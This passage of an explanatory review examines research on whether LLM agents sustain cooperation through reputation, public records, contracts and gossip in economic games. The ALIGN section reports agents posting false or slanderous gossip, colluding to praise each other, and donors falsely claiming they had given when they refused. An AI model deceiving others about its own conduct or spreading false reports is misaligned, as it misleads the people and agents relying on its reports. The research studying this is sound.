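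Some of the defections on these records were accidents. Each agent sets the probability of each move, the program draws one, and later partners see only the move drawn. An agent that sets a 90% probability of cooperating in every round has a 27% chance of at least one defection in a three-round record. According to Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable" even after recognising that one action was better.

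A zero or negative reward doesn't necessarily mean an agent reasoned badly either. The strategies that sustain cooperation in theory treat strangers as good from the start, so a good record can't earn an agent better treatment than no record. The simplest of these strategies punishes any defection in the visible history. An agent following it would cooperate with everyone in round one and then refuse many partners who had just cooperated.

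For an honest agent, the more important question is how much better it does than a cheat. Let *h* be the rate at which others cooperate with honest agents and *k* the rate at which they cooperate with known cheats:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 2*h* per round and one that always defects earns 1 + 2*k*. Honesty pays if *h* exceeds *k* by more than 0.5.
- In the trust game, a trustee that always shares earns 2 + 8*h* and one that always keeps the money earns 4 + 16*k*. Honesty pays if *h* is greater than 0.25 + 2*k*.

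If *k* is between 0 and 0.2, as the 80% to 100% defection rate suggests, the minimum *h* rises with *k* from 0.5 to 0.7 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.25 to 0.65 in the trust game. The overall rate was 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.67 in the trust game. Honest trustees therefore probably earned more than cheats, unless *k* was close to 0.2. Honest players in the prisoner's dilemma would have needed much better treatment than the average player received.

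### Longer games and longer memories

Tewolde and colleagues found that, with first-order records, cooperation fell as the chance of future rounds rose. In theory, it should rise, because a good record becomes more valuable. The table gives average points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2.

| Chance of another round | Rounds of history | First-order records | Higher-order records | Same partner |
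|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 3 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.86 |
| **0.8** | 3 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| **0.9** | 3 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| **0.8** | 2 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.85 |
| **0.8** | 4 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

The payoff averaging could produce this pattern without any change in behaviour. The study runs each game for a fixed number of rounds (15 when the continuation probability is 0.8) instead of ending it at random, then weights each round by the chance that the game would have reached it. Round one therefore makes up about 30% of the score when the continuation probability is 0.7, 20% when it is 0.8 and 10% when it is 0.9. If agents cooperate most at the start, the score will be highest when the probability is lowest.

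Suppose cooperation starts at 100%, drops to 58% in round two and 36% in round three, and eventually settles at 15%, whatever the chance of another round. The weighted averages would be 1.54, 1.43 and 1.30 points, close to the measured 1.54, 1.41 and 1.32. This doesn't prove that cooperation declined in this way, but it shows that the averages could fall without a higher chance of another round making agents less cooperative. A steep decline would also strengthen the case that the negative reward comes from comparing different stages of the game. With a fixed partner, cooperation may have held steady, which would explain why payoffs there show no trend.

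Tewolde and colleagues also report that shorter histories go with more cooperation, and suggest that models may handle long histories badly. Results are better with two rounds of history than with three, but differ little between three and four. A defection also drops out of a two-round history sooner, so more forgiveness could explain the improvement just as well as models finding shorter histories easier to handle.

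### Differences between models

The models that did best with a fixed partner did worst with public records. The second and third columns of this table use the 0-to-1 scale for all four games. The last two columns show points in the prisoner's dilemma with first-order records, first in the main experiment and then averaged over the five settings above.

| Model | Same partner | First-order records | Prisoner's dilemma, main experiment | Prisoner's dilemma, five settings |
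|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning** | 0.63 | 0.28 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning** | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 1.40 |

The ranking of models with records isn't reliable. Claude had the second-highest payoff in the main prisoner's dilemma experiment but the lowest over the five settings. Gemini without reasoning earned from 1.13 to 1.76 points, depending on the setting. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so they rely on totals across many experiments and don't claim that individual results are statistically significant.

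We also can't tell from payoffs which models rewarded good records. An agent's score depends on its partners' moves as well as its own, so a high score could come from cooperating with honest partners or from exploiting them.

### What the models wrote about their choices

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into 15 types of justification. They left out the version of Gemini without reasoning because it gave no explanations. In games with public records, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, a far higher share than under any other mechanism. Agents also often considered whether they could trust a partner or influence what others would do later.

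Agents did not mention reciprocity when partners changed, though it came up occasionally with a fixed partner, mostly from Claude and from Gemini with reasoning. They almost never appealed to social norms under any mechanism. This fits with agents using records mainly to predict a partner's behaviour, but a model told to maximise its points may explain its choices that way even if something else produced them.

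In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the project, Tewolde offers two explanations for the weak results. One is that records are hard to use, because an agent has to interpret a history, predict what the partner will do and choose a response. The other is that agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour, such as whether to excuse a refusal to help a defector. Tewolde adds that the results apply to these versions of each mechanism, and that a different reputation system might do better.

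Even if a system had an agreed norm, someone would still need to apply it. Wei and colleagues conclude that current language models tend to be too forgiving as judges of reputation to prevent exploitation in the long run. The agents in CoopEval, however, were unforgiving when deciding how to act toward a defector. How a model judges bad conduct may therefore not predict how it will respond when its own points are at stake.

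### Comparisons with people

Tewolde and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment in *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2001) that suggests people give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. The two results don't conflict, because the 2001 paper used "indirect" for upstream reciprocity, in which people reward someone other than the person who helped them, while CoopEval tests the downstream kind. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote.

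The evidence on whether people pass kindness on to others is also mixed. *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* describes results as generally inconclusive in experiments that rule out strategic motives, including an earlier version of Dufwenberg and colleagues' work. *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity* (Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen, 2013) found that people passed kindness on to others about as strongly as they returned it to a benefactor.

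People cooperate less when their partners keep changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Language models' cooperation fell by a similar proportion in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, from 77% to 41%. The payoffs and the length of the games differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that language models aren't unusual in cooperating less when partners change.

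Gao and Raffo's own tests of five small open models did not show the same fall in cooperation. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, whether its partners were fixed or shuffled, and the cooperation rate of Microsoft's Phi model rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with shuffled ones. The models with shuffled partners saw no record of a partner's conduct, so these results don't concern reputation. They do show that some small models cooperate at high rates by default, so a partner's good record could raise their cooperation only a little.

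### Mediators and contracts

With the two mechanisms that did best, agents don't have to judge a stranger. A mediator is a third party that agents can ask to play for them, and it follows a published plan based on how many of them do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that a player who doesn't delegate can't exploit one who does.

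A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A known cheat has the same reason to cooperate as an honest agent, so neither player needs to see the other's record.

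The agents wrote the contracts and mediators themselves, then voted on which one to use, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case. Voting may also have helped by giving agents a chance to coordinate, which they didn't have with public records. The comparison is therefore between whole procedures, and a reputation system in which agents first voted on a norm might narrow the gap.

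Contracts can also produce lopsided results. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's score varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice". Payments in the experiment are also automatic. A real market would need an escrow service or a court to enforce contracts, and reputation is most useful where those are missing or cost too much.

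### Selection and newer models

Tewolde and colleagues report that cooperation increases when agents with higher payoffs become more common. In their simulation, all models start with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gain share over 1,000 steps. The average score rises from 0.59 to 0.99 with a fixed partner and reaches about 1.00 with mediators or contracts. With no mechanism, it falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

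The simulation of selection did not cover groups with changing partners and public records. It requires a fixed payoff for each pairing of models, but in these groups an agent's payoff also depends on what its partners have experienced with everyone else. Selection could favour agents that reward good records or agents that exploit them, and the results for the other mechanisms don't show which.

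CoopEval tested models from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no direct replications with newer ones. In the closest follow-up, Kundu and colleagues tested similarity scores. Most of their models cooperated when the score was high, which suggests that they can act on information about a stranger when it is given as a single number. But they responded in much the same way whether or not the score was based on anything relevant to the game. A simple reputation score might therefore be easier for agents to use than a history of moves, but also easier for a dishonest seller to abuse if agents don't check where it came from.

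## Donor games played over generations of agents

Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of selection left out groups with public records, so it can't show whether a habit of favouring good donors survives competition. Vallinder and Hughes had already addressed that question in December 2024, with a donor game that ran for ten generations. They presented it the next year at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer versions.

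### How a generation works

Twelve agents running on the same model each write a one-sentence strategy. Each starts with 10 units, and they play 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Before deciding how much to give, the donor sees a chain of up to three past donations. The latest was made by the recipient, and the other two were made by the agent it gave to and by that agent's recipient.

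Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent ends one of the two games as a recipient. The six agents with the highest average score survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are prompted to modify this advice into their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten generations five times for each model, and ten more times for Claude.

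They write that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity, but that is impossible with 12 agents and 12 rounds. Because roles alternate, the six agents that give in round one only ever face the other six, so each possible pair meets twice on average. These repeat meetings probably matter little, because the prompt includes what a recipient earlier gave this donor only if that was the recipient's latest gift.

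### How much the agents gave

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average number of units at the end. Units compound, so modest differences in giving turn into enormous differences in wealth. If every agent gave the same share in every round, simple arithmetic gives these averages:

| Share everyone gives | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 10 |
| **10%** | 19 |
| **20%** | 37 |
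| **50%** | 390 |
| **75%** | 3,500 |
| **80%** | 5,400 |
| **100%** | 30,720 |

In Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both researchers, the host said the Claude agents finished with 3,000 to 5,000 units and the Gemini agents with a few hundred. The GPT-4o agents finished with so little that the chart of their runs in Vallinder and Hughes's conference paper only goes up to 40. By the arithmetic above, the Claude agents were giving roughly three-quarters of their units each time, the Gemini agents about half and the GPT-4o agents a fifth or less. A roughly fourfold difference in generosity therefore produced a hundredfold difference in wealth.

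The models also changed in different directions. The first two rows of this table show each model's best run, and the last two come from a version of the game with punishment.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average change in share given, per generation** | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| **Generations in which selection favoured generous agents** | 6 | Not stated | 2 |
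| **Encounters in which the donor punished** | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| **Effect of allowing punishment on final units** | Some increase | Large decrease | Little change |

Only Claude's average donation rose over the generations, and it didn't rise in two of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave an average of 44% and 47% in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold is doomed to mutual defection. This is a plausible guess based on very few runs, since the three most generous starts would match the three successful runs one time in ten even if the starting level made no difference. Donations rose for a while and then crashed in several Gemini runs, and they declined in all five GPT-4o runs.

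### Costly punishment

In the version with punishment, a donor can spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's, which is a stronger penalty than withholding a gift. The Gemini agents used it in one encounter out of seven and became much poorer.

The Claude agents became somewhat richer, and more of their runs succeeded, but they hardly ever punished anyone. They did so in 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in five runs, which is too rare to have done much to discipline free riders. Agents are told in the prompt that others may punish them, so the threat may have made them more generous. Runs also vary so much that the gains could be luck.

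### Whether the strategies reward or only punish

One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with 40% and then "donate the average of the recipient's last donation and the two preceding donations". A Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with 62%. After that it donated a weighted average of the same three donations, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own, plus 19 percentage points, capped at 89%. It had a separate rule for recipients who "donated less than 24% in their last round".

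These rules are precise enough to separate reward from penalty. The table shows what an agent would give under each rule and under two GPT-4o strategies. The amounts are calculated as if the other two donors in the chain had given the strategy's own opening share, and they leave out small adjustments for chance and the round number.

| Strategy | No record | Recipient gave nothing | Recipient gave 80% | Reward | Penalty |
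|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, generation 1** | 40% | 27% | 53% | 13 | 13 |
| **Claude, generation 10** | 62% | 25% | 89% | 27 | 37 |
| **GPT-4o, generation 1** | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| **GPT-4o, generation 10** | 6% | 6% | 9% | 3 | 0 |

The late Claude agent's written strategy gives more to good donors and less to bad ones, and both adjustments are at least twice as large as in the first generation. Even a recipient that gave nothing gets 25%. The late GPT-4o strategy has almost no reward and no penalty. It includes a raise when someone in the chain gave more than 50%, but caps the agent's own donations at 42%, so nobody could earn the raise if every agent followed it. The late Gemini strategy mentions both "rewarding consistent generosity" and punishing unfairness, but gives no numbers.

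Vallinder and Hughes don't break the agents' actual donations down by the recipient's record. These figures come from rules that a few agents wrote, and the agents may have applied them loosely.

Under such rules, generosity benefits a donor only if the next donor responds strongly enough. Because gifts double, a donor that gives one more unit gets it back if the next donor gives it half a unit more. If the two are equally rich, the next donor must therefore raise its share by at least half a point for each point the first donor adds. In a growing economy the next donor is usually richer, so the required increase is smaller. It is about 0.37 of a point when everyone gives half, and 0.30 when everyone gives three-quarters. Under the early Claude rule, the next donor raises its share by a third of a point, which is slightly too little when everyone gives half but enough when everyone gives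 three-quarters. Under the late rule, the increase is 0.76 of a point, easily enough in both cases. Because the required increase shrinks as giving rises, it could also explain why a slightly more generous start made such a difference.

The late rule has a weakness, though. If everyone followed it, the extra 19 points would push donations up to the 89% cap by about round three, whatever the agents thought of one another's records. Once everyone is at the cap, an agent could cut its donation to 64% and still receive 89% from the next donor. Agents following the rule would punish a miser but not a moderate free rider, so selection on wealth would favour the free rider.

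### Second-order information

In all three pairs of Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print, the early agent gives equal weight to three donations, only one of which the recipient made. The late agents judge the recipient more by its own conduct, putting 76% to 90% of the weight on the recipient's own donation.

The late agents use the rest of the record in a way that conflicts with the norms that do best in theory. Suppose a recipient previously gave only 30% to another agent. Under stern judging or simple standing, a donor should excuse this if that agent was a miser. But the late Claude agent in the table would give the recipient about 60% if that agent had previously given 80%, and only 45% if that agent had given nothing. It therefore penalises a recipient for having met a miser, even when the recipient was right to hold back.

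Hughes said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that Claude agents in preliminary tests seemed to punish justified and unjustified refusals equally. The players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment behaved in much the same way.

When donors saw only the recipient's latest donation instead of a longer record, giving rose less for Claude and no longer rose for Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer record may allow for more complex norms, or may just show agents how much the other agents around them usually give. The strategies fit the second explanation better, because agents that average the donations they see are partly copying what those agents give.

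### What could raise giving without reputation

A rise in giving over generations doesn't by itself show that agents care about records. Newcomers rewrite the survivors' strategies, and if Claude makes a strategy slightly more generous each time it rewrites one, giving will rise no matter who survives. Vallinder and Hughes noticed signs of such a bias and acknowledge that they haven't ruled it out. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

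*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this kind of drift can be. Its 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and rewritten copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control, the researchers removed and copied agents at random, so nothing favoured accurate ones. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, about half as much. That rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest caution in attributing a trend across generations to selection.

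The donor game has no such control, but there is some evidence of selection in which agents survived. If agents ignored records, each gift would leave the giver poorer than its rivals, and generous agents would usually drop out. In Claude's best run, selection favoured generous agents in six of the ten generations. That is only slightly better than chance, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect weak. But generous agents should do worse than chance if nobody rewards them, so they were probably getting back some of what they gave. In GPT-4o's best run, selection favoured them only twice.

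Vallinder and Hughes also didn't run the game without the record. Even the shortest record they used showed the recipient's latest donation. If Claude's giving rose just as fast with no record, or with some other agent's record, reputation could not be the cause. A full run with Claude cost $10.21, so this test would be cheap.

### Whether the agents could see the end coming

If Zhu and colleagues' objection to the game's fixed length holds, the agents that gave did so out of habit, or on the chance that others wouldn't reason backward from the last round, rather than to build a good reputation.

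But Zhu and colleagues' proof is about games that last a known number of rounds, and Vallinder and Hughes never told the agents how many there would be. Some agents guessed wrong. One late Claude strategy raised its percentages "until round 15" and lowered them afterwards. Under another, the agent would give 7 points more near the end, the opposite of what backward induction recommends. Without a known last round, giving can be in a donor's own interest, so the objection fails as stated, although this doesn't show that the agents gave for that reason.

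Selection could eventually bring the problem back. The prompt states the current round, and an agent that happened to stop giving in round 12 would finish richer than the rest. New agents would then learn from its strategy, even if no agent had worked out why it succeeded. Ten generations may be too few for this to happen.

### Mixed populations and newer models

In the same interview, Vallinder described an unpublished test with four agents of each model. Every generation added two new agents of each model, so selection couldn't eliminate either one. The mixed society did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, and its scores declined a little over time. Vallinder attributed this to the GPT-4o agents at first taking advantage of the generous ones, which then adjusted their strategies. If so, being able to withhold gifts from bad donors protected the Claude agents from further losses but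 did not sustain cooperation.

He also tried to make GPT-4o more cooperative. Telling its agents that others would repay cooperation made little difference. Giving them all the same agreeable personality raised their donations a lot, but they still didn't become more generous from one generation to the next. Prompts seem to change the level of giving much more easily than its trend across generations.

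Nobody seems to have repeated the donor game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), uses a method that Willis and colleagues had applied to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. A simulation then started with 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, and repeatedly replaced agents with copies of successful ones until only one attitude was left.

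The table averages results over three ways of prompting for the strategies. In the first column, four of the 12 agents start with each attitude, so each attitude would win 33% of the time by chance. In the second, a tenth of all moves go wrong and eight of the 12 agents start out aggressive, so the aggressive attitude would win 67% of the time by chance.

| Model | Cooperative agents take over | Aggressive agents take over |
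|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 47% | 54% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 45% | 62% |
| **GPT-4o** | 46% | 61% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 56% | 59% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 48% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 42% | 66% |

Zúñiga Bolívar points out that GPT-5.4 Mini is the most cooperative of the four new models, whereas GPT-4o came last in the donor game, and suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its maker. The change of game is a simpler explanation and is enough to account for the difference, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models that were far apart in the donor game, are level in the first column. The results are also little evidence of how the newer models would treat a stranger with a good record, because these strategies respond to how a partner has treated the agent itself, and the prompt tells the model which attitude to write for.

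Competition among mixed models may not favour cooperation either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 2,000 generations of social dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64, with simulated users copying the combinations of model and attitude that perform well. When agents put their own gain first, more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group. Gemini's group-minded strategies were less cooperative than Claude's and GPT's in all three games, so its earlier place between them did not hold here.

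## Groups that learn of conduct through gossip

Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game could rely on the records they saw because a program kept them. In many markets nobody keeps such records, and a buyer knows only what earlier buyers choose to say about a seller. These reports may be vague, mistaken or dishonest, so agents that use an accurate history well could still do badly with gossip.

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) to test whether self-interested agents can sustain cooperation through gossip alone.

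### How a report reaches the next donor

Each interaction in ALIGN has an actor, a witness and an audience. In the donation game, the donor is the actor, the recipient is the witness and all the other agents are the audience. A round works like this:

1. The donor reads a log of all earlier messages and its own past encounters. It then decides whether to pay 1 unit to give the recipient 5.
2. The recipient sees what the donor did and chooses one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. It writes a public message of fewer than 150 words in that tone.
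3. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read.
4. Both agents write short reflections on how to earn more, which they can reread in later rounds.

When the donor later becomes a recipient, its new partner can look up the message before deciding whether to give. The message describes what the donor did, and its tone shows what the writer thought of it. For example, after a donor named Max kept his money, one DeepSeek agent chose a critical tone and wrote that his repeated defection "undermines trust". Zhu and colleagues argue that such judgements help agents agree on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde suggested that the groups in CoopEval had no way to do this.

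The prompts favor the same outcome. They include a warning to the donor that the recipient's message will be "permanently logged and visible to all future agents". In the main experiments, they also include instructions for looking for an equilibrium. The agent should reason backward from the last round if the game has a known end, and otherwise check whether departing from its plan just once would leave it better off.

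### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in groups of nine agents and report averages over five runs. In the groups without gossip, agents are told in the prompt that nobody else will learn what the donor did. The table shows the share of donors that gave. Every column except the last covers games described in the prompt as endless.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
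|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| **Kimi K2** | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
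| **o4-mini** | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, but all eight gave at least 60% of the time with it. Results for Qwen and Gemini varied widely between runs. Qwen's average has a standard error of 0.24, so some of its groups must have cooperated almost fully while cooperation collapsed in at least one. This fits the theory, in which full cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria of this game.

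Zhu and colleagues stopped the "endless" games after 36 rounds, and only one pair of agents played in each round. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each agent had only eight encounters. The published image scores confirm this. They are exactly 4 where everyone always gave, so each agent was the donor in four of its eight encounters.

The games with a known end were just as long, and only the prompt's description of the game had changed, so that description caused DeepSeek and o4-mini to stop giving. But with four turns as a donor, the agents had little chance to show whether cooperation lasts. A group that cooperates for eight encounters might still stop cooperating after a few unlucky reports in a longer game.

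### What the donors were responding to

In theory, giving can benefit the giver in this game only if δ is at least 0.2. DeepSeek in reasoning mode, o4-mini and Qwen gave almost nothing when δ was 0.1 and more when it was 0.5, as self-interested agents should. GPT-4o mini always or nearly always gave, even when the prompt made future payoffs almost worthless. Llama gave less at 0.5 than at 0.1, which no theory of reputation would predict.

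One DeepSeek agent wrote out its calculation at δ = 0.5, estimating that cooperating was worth about 2 and defecting about −0.333. The formula for the repeated donation game also gives 2 for cooperating. The −0.333 is what an agent would get if it received nothing after a refusal but kept giving to others every other round. A punished agent would do better to stop giving and get 0, so the model underestimated the value of defecting, but cooperating is still worth more.

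Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. The pattern is clear for o4-mini, but the grouping is questionable. They count Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B as reasoning models, yet also describe them as weaker reasoners, and both are "Instruct" versions, which usually answer directly. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better test because it ran both with and without reasoning. It gave less often with reasoning at δ = 0.1 (0.00 against 0.27), but in both modes it never gave when the end was known and nearly always gave at δ = 0.99.

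The prompt's explanation of equilibria may also have influenced the answers. Without it, o4-mini and DeepSeek in reasoning mode still gave every time in the endless game. Kimi's rate of giving fell from 0.73 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.94 to 0.58, while Gemini's rose from 0.60 to 0.91. Zhu and colleagues report no such test for the game with a known end, where the prompt recommends the argument that leads to defection, so refusals to give in that game may partly reflect the prompt.

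All these results concern a donor's interest in its own reputation. In DeepSeek's fully cooperative groups, no donor ever refused, so there were no true reports of defection to act on. The donors gave because they expected someone to report on them. Experiments with people show a similar effect. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on how learning agents can discover cooperation through reputation, cites a 2019 study by Fehr and Sutter in which letting an observer gossip about a trustee raised both trust and trustworthiness. Much of that effect came from the observer's presence rather than the content of the messages.

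### How agents treated a persistent defector

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents act on reports about others by adding a "greedy" agent that always defects and never posts a message. The other agents cooperated with it much less than they did with one another. So gossip led agents to withhold help from the one with a bad reputation, in addition to encouraging good behaviour in general.

The greedy agent never helped anyone. The reasoning models criticised it in 92.2% of their messages about it, while the chat models criticised it in only 42.2% and praised it in 35.9%.

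The greedy agent made the test easier by never reporting the donors that refused it, so refusing did not hurt their reputations. A test in which the greedy agent complained about everyone who refused it would show whether readers of the log can tell a justified refusal from an ordinary one.

Comparing the greedy agent with the others gives a reputation gradient, but Zhu and colleagues don't report separately how agents treated recipients with no record. We can partly infer this for the most cooperative models. Roles alternate, so about half the agents first appear as recipients, before anyone has reported on them. In DeepSeek's fully cooperative groups, every one of these recipients received a gift. A good record couldn't raise that rate, so it brought no reward, and the whole gradient must have been a penalty for a bad record.

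The same is nearly true of o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, which refused at most 2% of the time. A cheat dealing with these models, as with the invented agent A, has a good reason to change its name. For Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, which refused more often, the split between reward and penalty is unknown.

### Gossip in other games

Zhu and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players reported on each other. With five agents and no repeated pairs, each agent played only four times. DeepSeek in reasoning mode still cooperated every time and o4-mini 95% of the time, but Llama's cooperation rate fell from 94% in the donation game to 17%, and Gemini's from 60% to 23%. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95% of the time with gossip and 91% without it, so gossip had little room to increase cooperation.

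Agents were also less harsh in this game. Only about four in ten messages about a defection were negative, even from reasoning models. Many of the witnesses had probably just defected themselves, which may have made them less inclined to criticise.

The average across the eight models was about 0.65, compared with 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues ran with accurate public records. This difference doesn't show that gossip works better than accurate records, because the benefit-to-cost ratio is 5 in ALIGN and only 2 in CoopEval, and ALIGN's prompts include far more explanation of why an agent's reputation matters.

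In Zhu and colleagues' trust game, an investor breaks even by getting back a third of the tripled sum. The table shows what agents did with gossip.

| Model | Share of holdings invested | Share of the tripled sum returned |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| **o4-mini** | 0.32 | 0.25 |
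| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On these averages, investing was profitable only with GPT-4o mini and the two versions of DeepSeek. The o4-mini agents faced the same threat of a bad report in both games. They gave almost every time in the donation game, but as trustees they returned too little for their investors to break even. So a model's generosity in one game is a poor guide to whether it will honour trust in another, even when it knows its partner will report on it.

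### False reports and collusion

Nobody instructed the witnesses in ALIGN to lie, but a Gemini agent praised a refusal and a Qwen agent condemned a gift. The Qwen agent told others to withhold cooperation from the donor until it showed "a willingness to reciprocate", and presented this as a duty to provide reliable feedback. The agent gained nothing from the false message, so it was more likely confused about what had happened than acting strategically.

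Zhu and colleagues argue that ALIGN withstands such messages, because cooperation stayed high and agents could check gossip against their own experience. However, the two models whose false messages they print had the lowest rates of cooperation in the donation game. Agents also have little opportunity to check gossip, because no pair meets twice and a donor therefore has no experience of its current partner. A donor can only learn that a particular witness is unreliable, for example when that witness lies about the donor itself, and discount the witness's other reports. Nobody tested whether the agents did this.

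People also act on imperfect gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a 2007 experiment in which participants based their behaviour on noisy third-party reports. Imperfect gossip can be useful if most of it is true and the errors don't all favour the same agents.

Collusion is harder to handle because its errors do favour particular agents. Zhu and colleagues report that ALIGN also resists a pair of colluding gossipers who praise each other and slander everyone else. But the rules of the donation game would give such a pair very little power. If the two colluders are among nine agents and follow the usual rules, they meet once, and only the recipient posts afterwards. Between them they can post one false compliment and seven slanders. By the end, the log contains four reports about each honest agent, and on average only one of the four would be from a colluder.

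Real accomplices wouldn't keep to those limits. Two sellers could trade with each other a hundred times, or one seller could run a hundred buying accounts, and each fake sale would produce another favorable report. ALIGN's result shows that agents can cope with a small minority of liars when every report requires a separate encounter with a new partner, but a market where anyone can easily post reports lacks that protection.

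### Donors that report on themselves

In another test, donors could also post a message about their own behaviour, truthful or not. The recipient still posted its own report, which would usually contradict a false claim. Zhu and colleagues measured how often donors told the truth. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often donors that refused to give claimed they had given, assuming that donors that gave always reported it correctly.

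| Model | Cooperation, recipient reports only | Cooperation, both report | Truthful self-reports | Refusals reported as gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Nearly half |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Nearly all |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 | A third |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Nearly all |
| **Kimi K2** | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 | Two-thirds |
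| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No refusals |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.36 | Two-thirds |
| **o4-mini** | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | About half |

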